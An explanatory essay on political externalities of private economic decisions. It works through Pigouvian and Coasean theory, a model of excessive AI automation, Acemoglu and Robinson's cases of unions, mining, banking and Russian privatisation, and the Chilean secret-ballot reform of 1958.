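# Political externalities of private economic decisions

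## Externalities, political power and the question to be settled

An externality is an effect of someone's choice on other people that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. Factory smoke is the usual example. A political externality is one that works by changing who holds political power or how well citizens can control government. The people making the choice may not be thinking about politics. For example, a landowner buys a machine, or a company buys its rival, and some years later different people can get what they want from the state. Political economists, who study how economic interests and political institutions shape each other, have looked for such effects in settings as different as Chilean estates in the 1950s and the ride-hailing company Uber.

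In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. The software company Salesforce had already replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses both cases to introduce a model of why firms might automate too much.

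Suppose a firm does what Salesforce did and answers the same calls with fewer people. That is an effect on output. Support workers elsewhere may have to accept lower wages, and rival firms may have to charge less. These are effects on prices. The layoffs may also change who can influence government. Four thousand people in one workplace can strike, pay union dues and put pressure on a local politician, all of which may be harder once they are scattered across other jobs. Meanwhile, the owners have more money, some of which they could spend on lobbying. Nobody in the transaction pays or receives anything for this change in political influence.

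### The standard treatment

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea of an externality its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He described a person A who, while providing a paid service to B, incidentally helps or harms other people, where nobody can charge those who gain or enforce compensation for those who lose. A considers only A's own return. If that return differs from the return to society, people acting in their own interest will put resources in the wrong places.

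Left alone, then, a chooser expands an activity until one more unit brings in just what it costs the chooser. The efficient amount, from which no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off, satisfies a different condition:

marginal private benefit = marginal private cost + marginal harm to others

CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a unit of an online economics textbook, uses the example of banana plantations whose pesticide runs into fishing waters. Bananas sell at $400 a ton, and the plantations produce 80,000 tons, the point at which growing one more ton costs them $400. The efficient output is 38,000 tons, where one more ton would cost the plantations $295 and the fishermen $105, a total equal to the price. The government can reach that output by capping production, by making the plantations compensate the fishermen, or by taxing each ton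 at $105. The tax is a Pigouvian charge, which is set equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Output is the same under all three policies, but the fishermen receive money only under compensation. To set the right tax, the regulator needs to know the marginal harm at the efficient output. A tax based on the marginal harm at the original 80,000 tons, which is $275, would reduce output too far.

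Sometimes the parties can resolve the problem without a regulator. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and negotiation costs little, people will bargain their way to the efficient outcome. Lemieux (2021), in *The Threat of Externalities*, gives the example of a hotel that earns $5 million a year beside a clean river and $2 million beside a dirty one, with a paper mill upstream that earns $1 million. If the mill has the right to pollute, the hotel can offer up to $3 million for it to stop, and the mill gains from anything above $1 million. At a price of $2 million, each gains $1 million. But with many mills and many hotels, the cost of finding everyone, agreeing on terms and enforcing them can cancel out the gain.

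Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas put the AI layoffs through this same machinery. In their model each of N identical firms saves an amount s on every task it hands to AI. The worker who used to do the task now spends less, and the industry loses sales of ℓ. But the automating firm bears only its own share of that loss, ℓ/N, and its rivals bear the rest. Automation also gets harder as it goes on: if α is the fraction of tasks already automated, fitting AI to the next one costs kα. A firm therefore stops where s = kα + ℓ/N. The level that would be best for all the firms together satisfies

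s = kα + ℓ/N + ℓ(1 − 1/N)

which is the general condition again, with the harm to rivals as the last term. That term is also the right tax per automated task. If AI costs 30% of the wage, workers recover 30% of their lost income and half of all wages go on the industry's product, then ℓ is 35% of the wage, and with seven firms the tax comes to 30% of it. Bargaining does not help here. Each firm's most profitable rate of automation is the same whatever its rivals do, so a promise to hold back would not last, and rivals cannot easily check one another's staffing. A tax authority could demand payroll and procurement records.

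This loss may not be an externality. Lemieux takes a formal definition from the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, under which an externality must not work through the price system. Effects that work through prices are called pecuniary externalities, and most economists exclude them because when a price falls, the buyer gains what the seller loses. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the lost spending reaches rival firms as a lower price for their product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count it as an externality anyway, in line with a literature on demand spillovers that goes back to 1943.

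The usual reason for ignoring price effects, that gains and losses cancel out, is weaker when those effects change politics. A fall in wages that moves a million dollars from staff to owners counts as zero in the standard sum, but it may have a net effect if money buys influence and influence changes the law. A political externality that works entirely through prices can therefore leave outsiders worse off for a long time. Acemoglu and Robinson (2013) argue more generally in *Economics versus Politics* that the distribution of income can affect which policies a society later adopts, so economists have a political reason to track it as well as an ethical one.

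### Two kinds of political power

A layoff can shift political power even though every worker keeps the vote, because political power does not come only from legal rights. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) draws the distinction on which most later work relies. De jure political power, such as the vote, is assigned by laws and constitutions. De facto political power comes from money, organisation, force or the ability to withhold something others need. Medieval peasants had no de jure power, but they sometimes had de facto power because they could revolt.

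On this account, de facto power has two sources, economic resources and a group's ability to act together when each member would rather let the others take the risks. Acemoglu and colleagues build their theory on resources alone, because they think nobody has a satisfactory account of when groups manage to organise. This limits the theory's use in a case like the Salesforce layoffs, where the dispersal of the workers might matter more than the money.

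In their theory, today's constitution and distribution of wealth together determine who has power. Those people choose the economic rules, which shape tomorrow's distribution of wealth, and they also influence tomorrow's constitution. Most of the time this cycle reproduces itself, since the rich and powerful choose rules that keep them so. Economists call the result a political equilibrium, meaning the policies and institutions that follow from a given distribution of political power and that no group with enough power wants to change. New technology or new trade can disturb it. In England until the sixteenth century, no group could muster enough de facto power to challenge the king. Then Atlantic trade and changes in the land market enriched merchants and landowners, and the seventeenth century brought civil war, the revolution of 1688 and firmer limits on the crown. A merchant who fitted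 out a ship presumably did it for the profit. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, a more constrained monarchy was partly a by-product of such decisions, and this political externality was welcome to most people with property.

The distinction also bears on a common reassurance about AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and looks to politics for protection against some kinds of disempowerment. That seems right about de jure power, but Acemoglu and colleagues point out that shifts in de facto power often leave the constitution in place but change how it works, including whether anyone respects it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda, cites a model in which automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile.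 Whether votes keep their force as economic power shifts is an empirical question that having the vote does not settle.

Power can also weaken without passing to anyone else. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) uses "political externality" for such a case. Some jobs teach people things that help them judge public policy. Employers pay for that knowledge only to the extent that it is useful at work, so when they reorganise the work they ignore the effect on the electorate. Voters may then become easier for politicians to fool, even if every citizen keeps the same vote and income.

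### Five questions for any case

Comparing the political effects of a Chilean estate and a software company requires asking the same questions about both, even though they seem to have little in common.

1. What is the private choice? Someone must have decided to hire, automate, buy or merge when they could have done otherwise. A law that a company lobbied for is a public decision, and belongs further down this list.
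2. How does one measure power? Vote shares, lobbying budgets and seats in a legislature are all imperfect stand-ins. Wealth on its own will not do, because the step from wealth to power is usually the very thing in dispute.
3. How does the choice change power? It might do so through money, organisation, dependence or knowledge. The causation may also run backwards: a firm with friends in government may find it easier to merge in the first place.
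4. How does power change policy? A group can gain influence and get nothing for it. A convincing case points to some decision that would otherwise have gone differently.
5. Who loses, by what yardstick, and who could correct it?

In Pigou's theory, the banana plantations harm the fishermen, the harm is measured in money, and the government corrects it. None of these three points applies easily to political externalities.

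Choosing a standard for political harm is difficult even before considering the role of government. Pigou knew that some harms resist what he called "the measuring rod of money", but he thought the distinction had formal rather than real importance and set it aside. A lost catch of fish has a price, but a shift in political power is not obviously a harm, because power is largely relative and one group's loss is another's gain. One could count the output a country forgoes under worse policies, or the income lost by the group whose influence fell, or one could hold that very unequal influence is bad whatever policies result. These standards can lead to different conclusions. For example, when tenants gain power at their landlord's expense, the landlord is poorer, but few people would want to tax the tenants for it.

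### When the regulator is part of what changes

According to CORE Econ, each of the textbook remedies works provided the government has the "means and inclination" to pursue efficiency, but governments may favour the more powerful side. The banana example resembles a real case in Guadeloupe and Martinique, where plantations used the pesticide chlordecone, which was on a list of carcinogens by 1979 but was not banned until 1993. In Unit 22 of its textbook *The Economy*, CORE Econ acknowledges that it had not until then asked why governments adopt some policies and not others, or how policies change as power does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise leave the political feasibility of their automation tax outside their model. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) points out that neoclassical theory gives firms no power to influence the rules of the game, although real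 firms have that power.

Acemoglu and Robinson list the usual justifications for leaving politics out: politicians may have enough reason to promote general welfare, politics may be random noise, or good economic policy may reliably produce good politics. Any of these would let an economist take the regulator's behavior as given. They argue instead that the political equilibrium may depend on the market failure itself, so correcting the failure can also shift political power. Trade unions are one of their examples.

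Pigou was less naive about government than his reputation suggests. He wrote that public authorities are liable to ignorance, sectional pressure and corruption. He added that regulated companies lobby permanently, and that the effect accumulates because lobbying deters honest people from entering government, which leaves corrupters freer. This comes very close to describing a political externality, but he treated it as a reason for caution about intervention. He was still hopeful, because he thought British government had become more honest over the previous century and expert commissions with long terms of office could escape most electoral pressure. He may have been right about the commissions, but whoever appoints their members may still face that pressure.

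A legislature might want to charge the firm that replaces its staff for the political harm as well as for the lost spending. But if layoffs across the economy have already moved influence from workers to owners, the legislature now listens more to the owners and will tend to set the charge too low or not impose one. The larger the shift in power, the larger the charge ought to be and the less likely anyone is to impose it. Pollution does not normally create this problem, because pesticide in the water does not by itself give the planters more say over the pesticide tax. A legislature could act before influence moves, but then it would have to put a price on policies that nobody has yet adopted.

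Bargaining runs into trouble as well. The owners might promise the workers a permanent share of the gains in return for their consent, but nothing would hold them to it once they had the upper hand. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a commitment problem, meaning that people with political power cannot bind themselves not to use it in their own interest, so their promises of later compensation are not credible. Voters who promise not to regulate a company face a similar problem. Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, argues instead that legislators, lobbyists and chief executives can bargain with one another easily while most citizens cannot join in, so policy itself harms outsiders much as a steel mill does. If Holcombe is right, making it easier for citizens to organise would help a great deal, but if the obstacle is commitment, even a perfectly organised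 public could not secure a binding promise.

Lemieux concludes from such worries that a correct Pigouvian tax would require politicians to be angels who ignore special interests, so governments should mostly define property rights and let people trade. This argument has force as a warning about badly set taxes. It is less persuasive when the harm is a growing influence over government, because governments also define the property rights, and the influence can build up if a government leaves the choice alone.

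One response is to keep Pigou's theory and treat lost political influence as one more harm to outsiders that someone should estimate and charge for. The other, taken by Acemoglu, Robinson and Zingales, is to let the government's behaviour depend on the private choices under study. This seems more realistic, but it requires evidence for every step from the choice to the policy, and it may leave nobody able to correct the harm. Does this second approach explain actual cases better than the standard theory of externalities, and where does it fall short?

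## Acemoglu and Robinson on unions, mines and banks

Economists call an inefficient outcome of private choices, such as pollution or monopoly, a market failure, and they usually advise governments to remove it if they can. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economics versus Politics* that this advice can leave a country worse off, because the balance of political power may depend on the failure. A trade union that pushes its members' wages above the market rate, for example, creates what most textbooks would call an inefficiency. But the union may also be the main organised check on employers' influence over government, and a government that reduces the union's power over wages may weaken that check.

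Acemoglu and Robinson write about public policy, and most of their cases begin with a government decision. Much of the effect then comes from private choices, such as whether a worker joins a union or a bank buys another bank.

### A model in two periods

Suppose a government sets a policy x1 today, and whoever holds power later sets a policy x2. W1 and W2 are society's welfare in the two periods. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the periods have no economic link, so any link between them must be political. They also assume that the first government has some freedom of choice, since advice would be pointless if vested interests had already determined the policy.

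If politics did not connect the periods either, the best x1 would be the one at which W1′ = 0, where a little more of the policy adds nothing to welfare today. But today's policy makes some groups stronger and others weaker. It therefore fixes the distribution of power tomorrow, p2 = π(x1), and that distribution fixes tomorrow's policy, x2 = ξ(p2). A government that cares about both periods should choose x1 so that

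W1′(x1) + W2′(x2) · dξ/dp2 · dπ/dx1 = 0

The first term is the ordinary one. The second has three factors. From right to left, they are how much a small increase in today's policy shifts power, how much that shift changes later policy, and how much the change in later policy affects welfare. If today's policy does not shift power, or if power does not affect later policy, the second term is zero and the government can ignore politics.

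A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose welfare today is W1 = 10x − x², where x is the extent of a policy such as deregulation, so each further step adds less than the last. Suppose also that later policy equals today's and that later welfare is W2 = −x². A government that ignores politics picks x = 5, which maximises welfare today at 25. Later welfare is then −25, so the total is 0. A government that counts both periods maximises 10x − 2x² and picks x = 2.5. Welfare today is then 18.75, a quarter lower, but the later loss is only 6.25, three quarters smaller, so the total is 12.5.

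To show which reforms a government should worry about, Acemoglu and Robinson rank policies by how much they favour the groups that already have the most power, and assume that later policy would favour those groups too much even without reform. A reform that favours them further gives them more power, which they use to push later policy even further from what is best for society. So the reforms that need most care are those that enrich already dominant groups or weaken the groups that counterbalance them. If a reform strengthens the counterbalancing groups, the second term can be positive, and a government then has reason to go beyond the point where W1′ = 0.

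### The same model with a thousand choosers

In the *Economics versus Politics* model, one government chooses one policy. The version below, which is not in the paper, adapts the model to private choices.

Suppose a thousand people each choose their own x and earn 10x − x² from it. Later policy follows the average of their choices and harms each person by the square of that average. Someone who raises x by one unit moves the average by only a thousandth, which barely changes the harm to that person, so each person picks about 5. Each then earns about 25, loses about 25 to the policy, and ends up with roughly nothing. If they had all picked 2.5, each would have ended up with 12.5.

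A Pigouvian charge, the standard remedy, works here, at least in theory. When the average is 2.5, one more unit from one person does about 5 of harm in total to the others. With a charge of 5 per unit, each person chooses x so that 10 − 2x = 5, which gives x = 2.5. As with the pesticide tax on bananas, the regulator has to set the charge equal to the marginal harm at the efficient level. The marginal harm at the level people choose when left alone is 10, and a charge of 10 would end the activity.

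The regulator has no good measure of the political link. The right charge would be 2 if later policy moved only half as far as the average choice, and 8 if it moved twice as far, so the regulator would have to know in advance how far policy would move. That depends on π and ξ, and the historical cases are an attempt to find out what form they take.

### Wages, gold and diamonds

A rent is income above what a person or firm needs to stay in an activity. Union members who earn more than they could elsewhere receive a rent, and Acemoglu and Robinson think this is one of the main reasons people join. A policy that cuts this rent will therefore shrink unions even if it doesn't change the right to organise. They suggest that freer trade had this effect in the United States from the 1970s, because competition made it harder for some private-sector unions to raise wages.

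Unions also shape national politics. They founded and funded the Labour Party in Britain and the Social Democratic parties of Scandinavia. In Brazil, under a military dictatorship, a strike at the Scânia truck factory in São Bernardo began a wave of strikes across the country. The strikers wanted better pay and conditions, but the Workers' Party grew out of their movement and helped force the army from power. Their leader, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, later recalled that "in struggling for wages, the working class won a political victory". Workers' ability to organise also matters a great deal in Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier theory, in which elites share power under the threat of revolution.

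These examples are of unions that succeeded. Right-to-work laws provide a better test. Under these laws, which only some American states have passed, workers in a unionised workplace can refuse to pay the union even though it still bargains for them. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) compares neighbouring counties across the border between a state that had passed such a law and one that had not, over elections from 1980 to 2016. After a law passed, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to the county across the border, and turnout fell by 2 to 3 points. Unions' share of campaign contributions fell by about 1.25 points. Fewer people from working-class jobs sat in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy moved to the right, including on the minimum wage.

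That is evidence for both steps of the model, from weaker unions to less power for their allies and from there to different laws. The second step is harder to establish because a state's laws apply to the whole state, which leaves no neighbouring counties to compare, and only seven states passed a right-to-work law in the period. *Right to Work or Right to Vote?* (Frymer, Grumbach and Hill, 2025) uses an index of electoral rules, including voter registration, waiting times at polling places and the drawing of districts. Scores in states that adopted right-to-work laws after 2000 fell by about half a standard deviation relative to states that did not, even allowing for Republican control of the state government. Indiana and Michigan had redrawn their districts at about the same time as they passed the law, but the result holds when those two states are excluded. Frymer and colleagues still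 advise caution, because a coalition that wants weaker unions may also want to restrict voting, and would then do both.

Legislators were aware of the politics of these laws. When the US Senate debated the 1947 act that authorised them, the Texas senator Wilbert Lee O'Daniel complained that unions used compulsory dues to elect their friends. Feigenbaum and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the situation is a political one". Economists who judge such a law only by its effects on wages and employment may be leaving out the reason it passed.

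The right-to-work evidence also doesn't test Acemoglu and Robinson's first step, that cutting the wage premium is enough to weaken unions, because these laws reduce union funds directly. Studies of close union elections, which Feigenbaum and colleagues cite, find little sign that a union victory raises wages. If new American unions bring no premium, a smaller premium cannot explain why workers don't form them. It might still matter for older unions in industries with profits to share.

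One of these studies does start from a private choice. Matzat and Schmeißer (2022), in *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?*, matched 6,063 votes on whether to unionise a workplace with the political donations of people who worked there, then compared workplaces where the union won with those where it lost. After a win, the gap between workers' donations to Democrats and to Republicans moved 12 percentage points towards the Democrats. Among managers it moved 20 points, although they might have resented the union and given more to its opponents. The shift appears among people who donated both before and after the vote, so it is not only due to new staff. It was smaller in states with right-to-work laws. The workers were voting on representation at their own workplace, but the result also affected donations to candidates for public office. Donors may not resemble their colleagues,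 though, and donations are only one source of power.

In *Economists and the theory of politics* (2013), Farrell concluded from Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that unions are often well worth their deadweight cost, the output a country loses because of the distortions they cause. Acemoglu and Robinson do not go that far. They accept that limiting a union's power over wages is sometimes the right policy, and they do not estimate either the benefits of unions or their deadweight cost.

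Their mining example also depends on rents. When anyone may dig for gold or diamonds, each miner leaves less for the others and too many people dig. The efficient solution is to give one large company exclusive rights, since it can plan for the long term.

Australia took the inefficient course of letting individuals mine its gold. After prospectors found gold in New South Wales and Victoria in 1851, local landowners wanted either to ban mining, because they feared losing their farm workers, or to lease the land to large enterprises. But the gold lay on Crown land, and the British government, which was wary of the colonial elite, issued a licence to dig to anyone who paid 30 shillings a month. Half the men in Victoria were soon on the goldfields, including 38 of Melbourne's 40 police constables. Miners had to pay whether or not they found anything, and in 1854 they formed the Ballarat Reform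 League to demand an end to the licences and a vote for every man. Some refused to pay, took up arms and built a stockade at Eureka. Thirty miners and five policemen died when armed police stormed it.

A commission then replaced the monthly fee with a £1 annual licence, which entitled its holder to vote under Victoria's constitution. Eight miners won seats in the Legislative Council in 1855. The next year the Council voted 33 to 25 to introduce what Acemoglu and Robinson call the world's first effective secret ballot. All eight miners voted in favour, and without them the vote would have been tied. Political externalities can rarely be traced so clearly from a private decision, here the decision to go and dig, to a law that might otherwise have failed.

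Sierra Leone's colonial government chose efficiency in 1935, when it gave one company, the Sierra Leone Selection Trust, practically exclusive rights to the country's diamonds. The company recovered nearly all the stones in the ground it worked, far more than small diggers did, and brought the government more revenue. It also had its own security force. When a local elite of chiefs and their allies gained control of the legislature in 1952, they kept the monopoly, taxed it more heavily and helped to punish illegal diggers. The same elite founded the country's first political parties with little input from anyone else, and after independence in 1961 the country slid into one-party rule.

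The contrast is suggestive, but a comparison of two countries can't settle much. The secretary of the Ballarat Reform League had been a Chartist in Wales, and the league took many of its demands from Chartism, a working-class movement for wider political participation. Acemoglu and Robinson say that other parts of Sierra Leone's history worked against democracy. Sierra Leone also had small miners. It may have had 75,000 illegal diggers by 1956, enough to overwhelm the security forces, but they formed no reform league. Perhaps large groups of people with a rent to defend will organise only if the law lets them hold it openly.

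### Merchants, bankers and oligarchs

Income can shift political power without any change in who is organised. Atlantic trade strengthened the English merchants who helped to limit the crown. In Spain and Portugal, the crown monopolised trade with the Americas and decided who could take part, so the profits strengthened monarchs who were already dominant and weakened their parliaments. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the difference to who received the money. In the model's terms, one more voyage had a positive political effect in England and a negative one in Spain, so the same tax or subsidy on Atlantic trade would have been right in one country and wrong in the other.

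Acemoglu and Robinson use American banks as a modern example, drawing on *13 Bankers* by Simon Johnson and James Kwak. Rules that came out of the Great Depression stopped banks from operating across state lines and kept ordinary banking separate from investment banking. Many of these rules made little economic sense, and research found that removing some of them spurred growth. Regulators ended fixed commissions on share trading in 1975, and limits on savings account interest ended in 1980. Between 1980 and 2005 the financial sector's profits grew by 800% in real terms, compared with 250% for other businesses. From 1998 to 2007 the sector earned about 30% of all private-sector profits.

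The financial sector's contributions to political campaigns then rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006, when the next largest donor, health care, gave $100 million. Congress lifted most limits on interstate banking in 1994, which set off the mergers that formed JPMorgan Chase and other national banks, and in 1999 it removed most of the remaining barriers between commercial and investment banking. Acemoglu and Robinson think the rules that the industry avoided may have mattered more than these changes, especially rules on the complex mortgage-backed products at the centre of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Donations have kept growing, and OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups*, a database of political money, puts contributions from finance, insurance and real estate at $2.66 billion for the 2023–24 elections. Most of that went to groups outside the parties and campaigns, so it is not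 directly comparable with the 2006 figure.

It may have been impossible to get the economic gain without the political harm. When states let banks open branches freely, loan losses and operating costs fell sharply, and borrowers received much of the benefit through lower interest rates. According to the Cato Institute's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, much of the improvement came from well-run banks expanding and taking business from badly run ones. But Gibson Brandon and Odabasioglu find that larger banks are more likely to lobby. If both are right, the reform raised efficiency partly by making some banks bigger, and so shifted business toward the banks most likely to lobby.

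Banks tend to open branches before elections in the districts of politicians who oversee their regulators, according to research described by Chicago Booth, and regulators take less enforcement action in the following year. The research suggests that even an ordinary decision like where to open a branch can affect regulation, though it does not show that banks are buying votes. A bank that chooses a site for this reason is, however, taking the political effect into account.

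In *What Drives Deregulation?*, Kroszner and Strahan show that the relative strength of interest groups helps to explain when each state relaxed its rules on bank branching. Large banks and small firms that depended on bank loans stood to gain, while small banks and rival insurance companies stood to lose. The same factors help to explain how members of Congress voted on interstate branching. So the model's "window of policy opportunity" may never have existed, because the banks' power helped to bring about the reform that is supposed to have made them powerful. Their power could have been both a cause and a result of deregulation, but then their profits and donations after 1980 do not show how much of their influence came from deregulation.

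Branch deregulation reduced income inequality by raising lower incomes, according to an abstract by the economists Thorsten Beck, Ross Levine and Alexey Levkov, quoted in Future of Capitalism's *Bank Deregulation and Income Inequality* (2010). Acemoglu and Robinson expect the most political trouble from reforms that increase inequality, but this one made households more equal and may still have strengthened the largest banks. A change in power may not appear in income statistics if the money behind it belongs to a few companies.

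Witko (2015), in *Financialization is more rapid when interested sectors are more active in politics*, compared bankers' political mobilisation, measured by how much of their trade magazine dealt with politics, with the growth of finance as a share of the American economy from 1949 to 2005. Finance grew faster when bankers were more mobilised and after major deregulation, and more slowly when unions were strong. Democratic control of government also slowed it, but not when unions were weak and the Democrats relied more on professionals' votes. These results are consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's speculation that the decline of unions helped speed up financial deregulation. However, they are correlations from one country, and the influence may run both ways. Kollmeyer and Peters, in *Financialization and the Decline of Organized Labor*, studied 18 rich countries from 1970 to 2012 and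 argue that the growth of finance weakens unions.

The Russian privatisation of the 1990s began with an attempt to spread ownership widely. For a fee of 25 roubles, every adult could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and use it to bid for shares in state companies. By January 1993, 97% of Russians had collected one. But the law also let workers and managers buy 51% of their own firm's voting shares at a discount, so insiders received most of the assets. In 1995 the government borrowed from banks against its shares in twelve highly profitable companies and never meant to repay. The banks then sold the shares to themselves in auctions where outside bids did not count.

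Workers owned half of the average Russian enterprise in 1994 and 36% in 1999. By 2005, 71% of medium and large enterprises in industry and communications had a single shareholder with half the stock. To the extent that this happened because workers sold their shares, it was a political externality, because a worker who needed cash had no reason to consider what concentrated ownership might do to a new democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the effect was large. In their account, the sales enriched a few well-connected men, the public regarded their wealth as illegitimate, and Vladimir Putin's security services could easily take back assets held by so few people.

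Some of the economists who advised on Russia's privatisation had expected that taking firms away from politicians would remove politics from the economy. The new owners did invest heavily at first, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that privatisation was initially good for the economy. It is much less certain that a slower or fairer sale would have prevented authoritarian rule. Neighbouring Belarus kept most of its large state firms through the 1990s and still became authoritarian, and a Russian government that had kept the oil companies would have controlled them without having to take them back.

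### The bargains that keep politicians in office

A reform can also fail because the inefficient policy it removes was keeping a group loyal to the government. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "political incentive constraints" for what a leader has to provide to the groups whose support keeps the government in power. In Ghana at the start of the 1970s, an overvalued currency and low official crop prices hurt farmers but gave cheap food to city dwellers, who mattered more politically. Under pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Prime Minister Kofi Busia agreed to devalue the currency by 44% in December 1971. Riots followed, and within about two weeks the army had overthrown Busia and reversed the devaluation.

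Sierra Leone fared worse. Its rulers had held their coalition together with public jobs, contracts and the profits of a state board that paid farmers as little as 40% of the world price for their crops. As the economy declined in the 1980s, IMF austerity left President Joseph Momoh with much less to hand out. The political scientist William Reno argues that Momoh then turned to force. In 1990 Momoh tried to use the army to seize the diamond fields, and resentment in the east helped to fuel a ten-year civil war. The effect of the reforms seems hard to separate from that of the economic collapse that made them necessary, since either would have left Momoh with less to give away.

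This mechanism has the least to do with private choices, because a government or an international lender acts first. A company could trigger it by closing a plant where a politician had been giving jobs to supporters, but Acemoglu and Robinson give no example of this.

### Would any reform be safe?

Acemoglu and Robinson rightly describe their mechanisms as "mainly illustrative". They chose episodes in which politics plainly mattered, and nobody knows how many similar reforms passed without trouble. This leaves them open to the objection that almost every reform changes somebody's income, so a determined opponent can always describe a way it could end badly. An industry could use such a story to defend its tariff.

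They reply that they are not proposing a general bias against good economic policy. They think economists should keep looking for market failures and ways to fix them, and should study the politics most carefully when a reform would shift income or rents towards groups that are already dominant. This rule gives no reason to keep a tariff that protects a powerful industry, because removing the tariff would weaken the industry.

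Acemoglu and Robinson also use the rule to distinguish their argument from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. In that theory, fixing one market failure can make matters worse while another remains. For example, a polluting monopolist already produces too little to keep its price high, so a pollution tax cuts output further and may do more harm than good. Both failures in this example are economic and exist at the same time. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument needs only one market failure, because the damage comes later, through a change in political power. They also say where to look for reforms that will backfire, while the theory of the second best gives no general guide.

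The rule fits Acemoglu and Robinson's cases of the Spanish crown and of unions in a country where employers are already dominant. It fits Russia less well, because the reform there created a dominant group that had barely existed before. In Ghana it would have been falsely reassuring, because the devaluation took income away from politically powerful city dwellers, who helped to bring down the government. The rule was designed for the effects of rents and inequality, so a government also has to consider whether the losers are strong enough to retaliate.

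Applying the rule also requires deciding which group is dominant, and the answer can differ between state and national politics. In a state where small local banks had influence over the legislature, letting large banks open branches would have weakened the dominant group, so under the rule it should have caused little concern. But when state after state made the same decision, it helped to produce national banks with far more influence in Washington than the local banks had ever had.

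## Chile's landlords and the secret ballot of 1958

In rural Chile before 1958, a rent gave landowners control of their workers' votes, whereas the rents that Acemoglu and Robinson describe helped workers to organise. The permanent workers on the large estates, called inquilinos, lived there with their families, often in positions they had inherited. Most were better off than the migrant labourers outside the estates, but their landlords could evict them at will.

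Before the 1958 reform, a Chilean landlord could also find out how his workers voted, because each party printed its own ballot paper and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Only literate people could register, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, then often gave them ballots for the landlord's preferred party and took them to the polls. The economist David Ricardo had written of similar English voters in 1824: "It is not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord."

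In *Land and Power* (2006), Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson try to explain why landlords found this worth doing, beginning with the harvest.

### How a rent buys a vote

A landlord can see what a worker's plot produces but not how hard the worker tried. Suppose effort costs the worker e, and a good harvest comes with probability h if he makes the effort and with a lower probability l if he doesn't. The landlord cannot fine a man who owns nothing. All he can do after a bad harvest is withhold the wage and dismiss him, and dismissal only hurts if the job is worth more than working for oneself on an income of w a season. Over the whole time that the worker expects to keep the job, the rent he needs is worth

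le/(h − l) − w

If e is 10, h is 0.9, l is 0.6 and w is 12, the rent is worth 8. The rent grows as h and l get closer together, because the harvest is then a poorer guide to effort, and it shrinks as life outside the estate improves.

The landlord pays this rent to get a good harvest, but once he is paying it he can threaten to take it away for other reasons. Baland and Robinson assume that workers prefer the left and landlords the right. Let p be what a party will give for a vote, in money or favours, and let σ be the value a worker puts on voting as he likes. A self-employed man can sell his vote to the left and have both. A worker whose landlord controls his vote has neither, but he has his rent. He will accept the bargain without a rise in pay if

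rent per season ≥ p + σ

If p is 3 and σ is 2, the landlord can sell a vote for 3 that the worker values at 5. A worker who earns a rent of 8 a season will give up his vote to keep his job, so the landlord gains 3 at no extra cost. If the rent is 4, the landlord has to raise the wage by 1 and still gains 2. With no rent, he would have to pay the worker 5 for a vote he could sell for only 3. Controlling votes is therefore profitable only when the rent is larger than σ.

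A worker who loses his job gets his vote back, which makes dismissal less frightening, so the landlord may have to pay him slightly more to keep him working hard. Baland and Robinson assume that the vote sells for enough to cover the extra pay.

The model also explains why parties in many countries got rural votes from employers. In the example, a right-wing party has to pay a left-leaning smallholder 5 for his vote, but a landlord will supply a worker's vote for 3.

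Each extra worker brings the landlord a vote as well as a larger harvest. If the wage is W and a vote is worth p to the landlord, he hires as though the wage were W − p, so he employs some workers who add less to the harvest than they are paid. More land lets him employ more people productively, so he also bids more for land. Competition between landlords then raises the price of land until it includes the value of the votes that come with it.

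Smallholders would still outbid the landlords if they could borrow. A family working for itself needs only w, while a landlord pays a net W − p for each worker, which is more than w whenever the worker's rent, W − w, exceeds the price of the vote, p. The estates in the model therefore depend on a failure in the credit market as well as on visible voting.

### The right-wing vote before and after

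On 31 May 1958 a new law replaced the parties' own ballots with a single official ballot that listed every party. Politicians could largely predict the effect. In the debate, the Socialist senator Martones told the Conservatives that without the old system his party would have 18 senators instead of 9, and theirs would have two or three.

Baland and Robinson compare the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. They measure the reach of the estates by dividing the number of inquilinos, taken from farm censuses, by the number of registered voters. The right-wing parties' percentage of the vote changed as follows:

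| Municipalities | 1957 | 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos than the median | 32.1 | 15.9 | −16.2 |
| More inquilinos than the median | 49.1 | 18.8 | −30.3 |
| Gap | 17.0 | 2.9 | −14.1 |

The right lost heavily everywhere, so around half of its fall in the inquilino municipalities would probably have happened anyway, but the other half needs explaining. In the main regression, the coefficient on inquilinos is 0.438 in 1957 and falls by 0.435 by 1965. Ten more inquilinos per hundred voters were associated with 4.4 more percentage points for the right before the reform and almost none after it.

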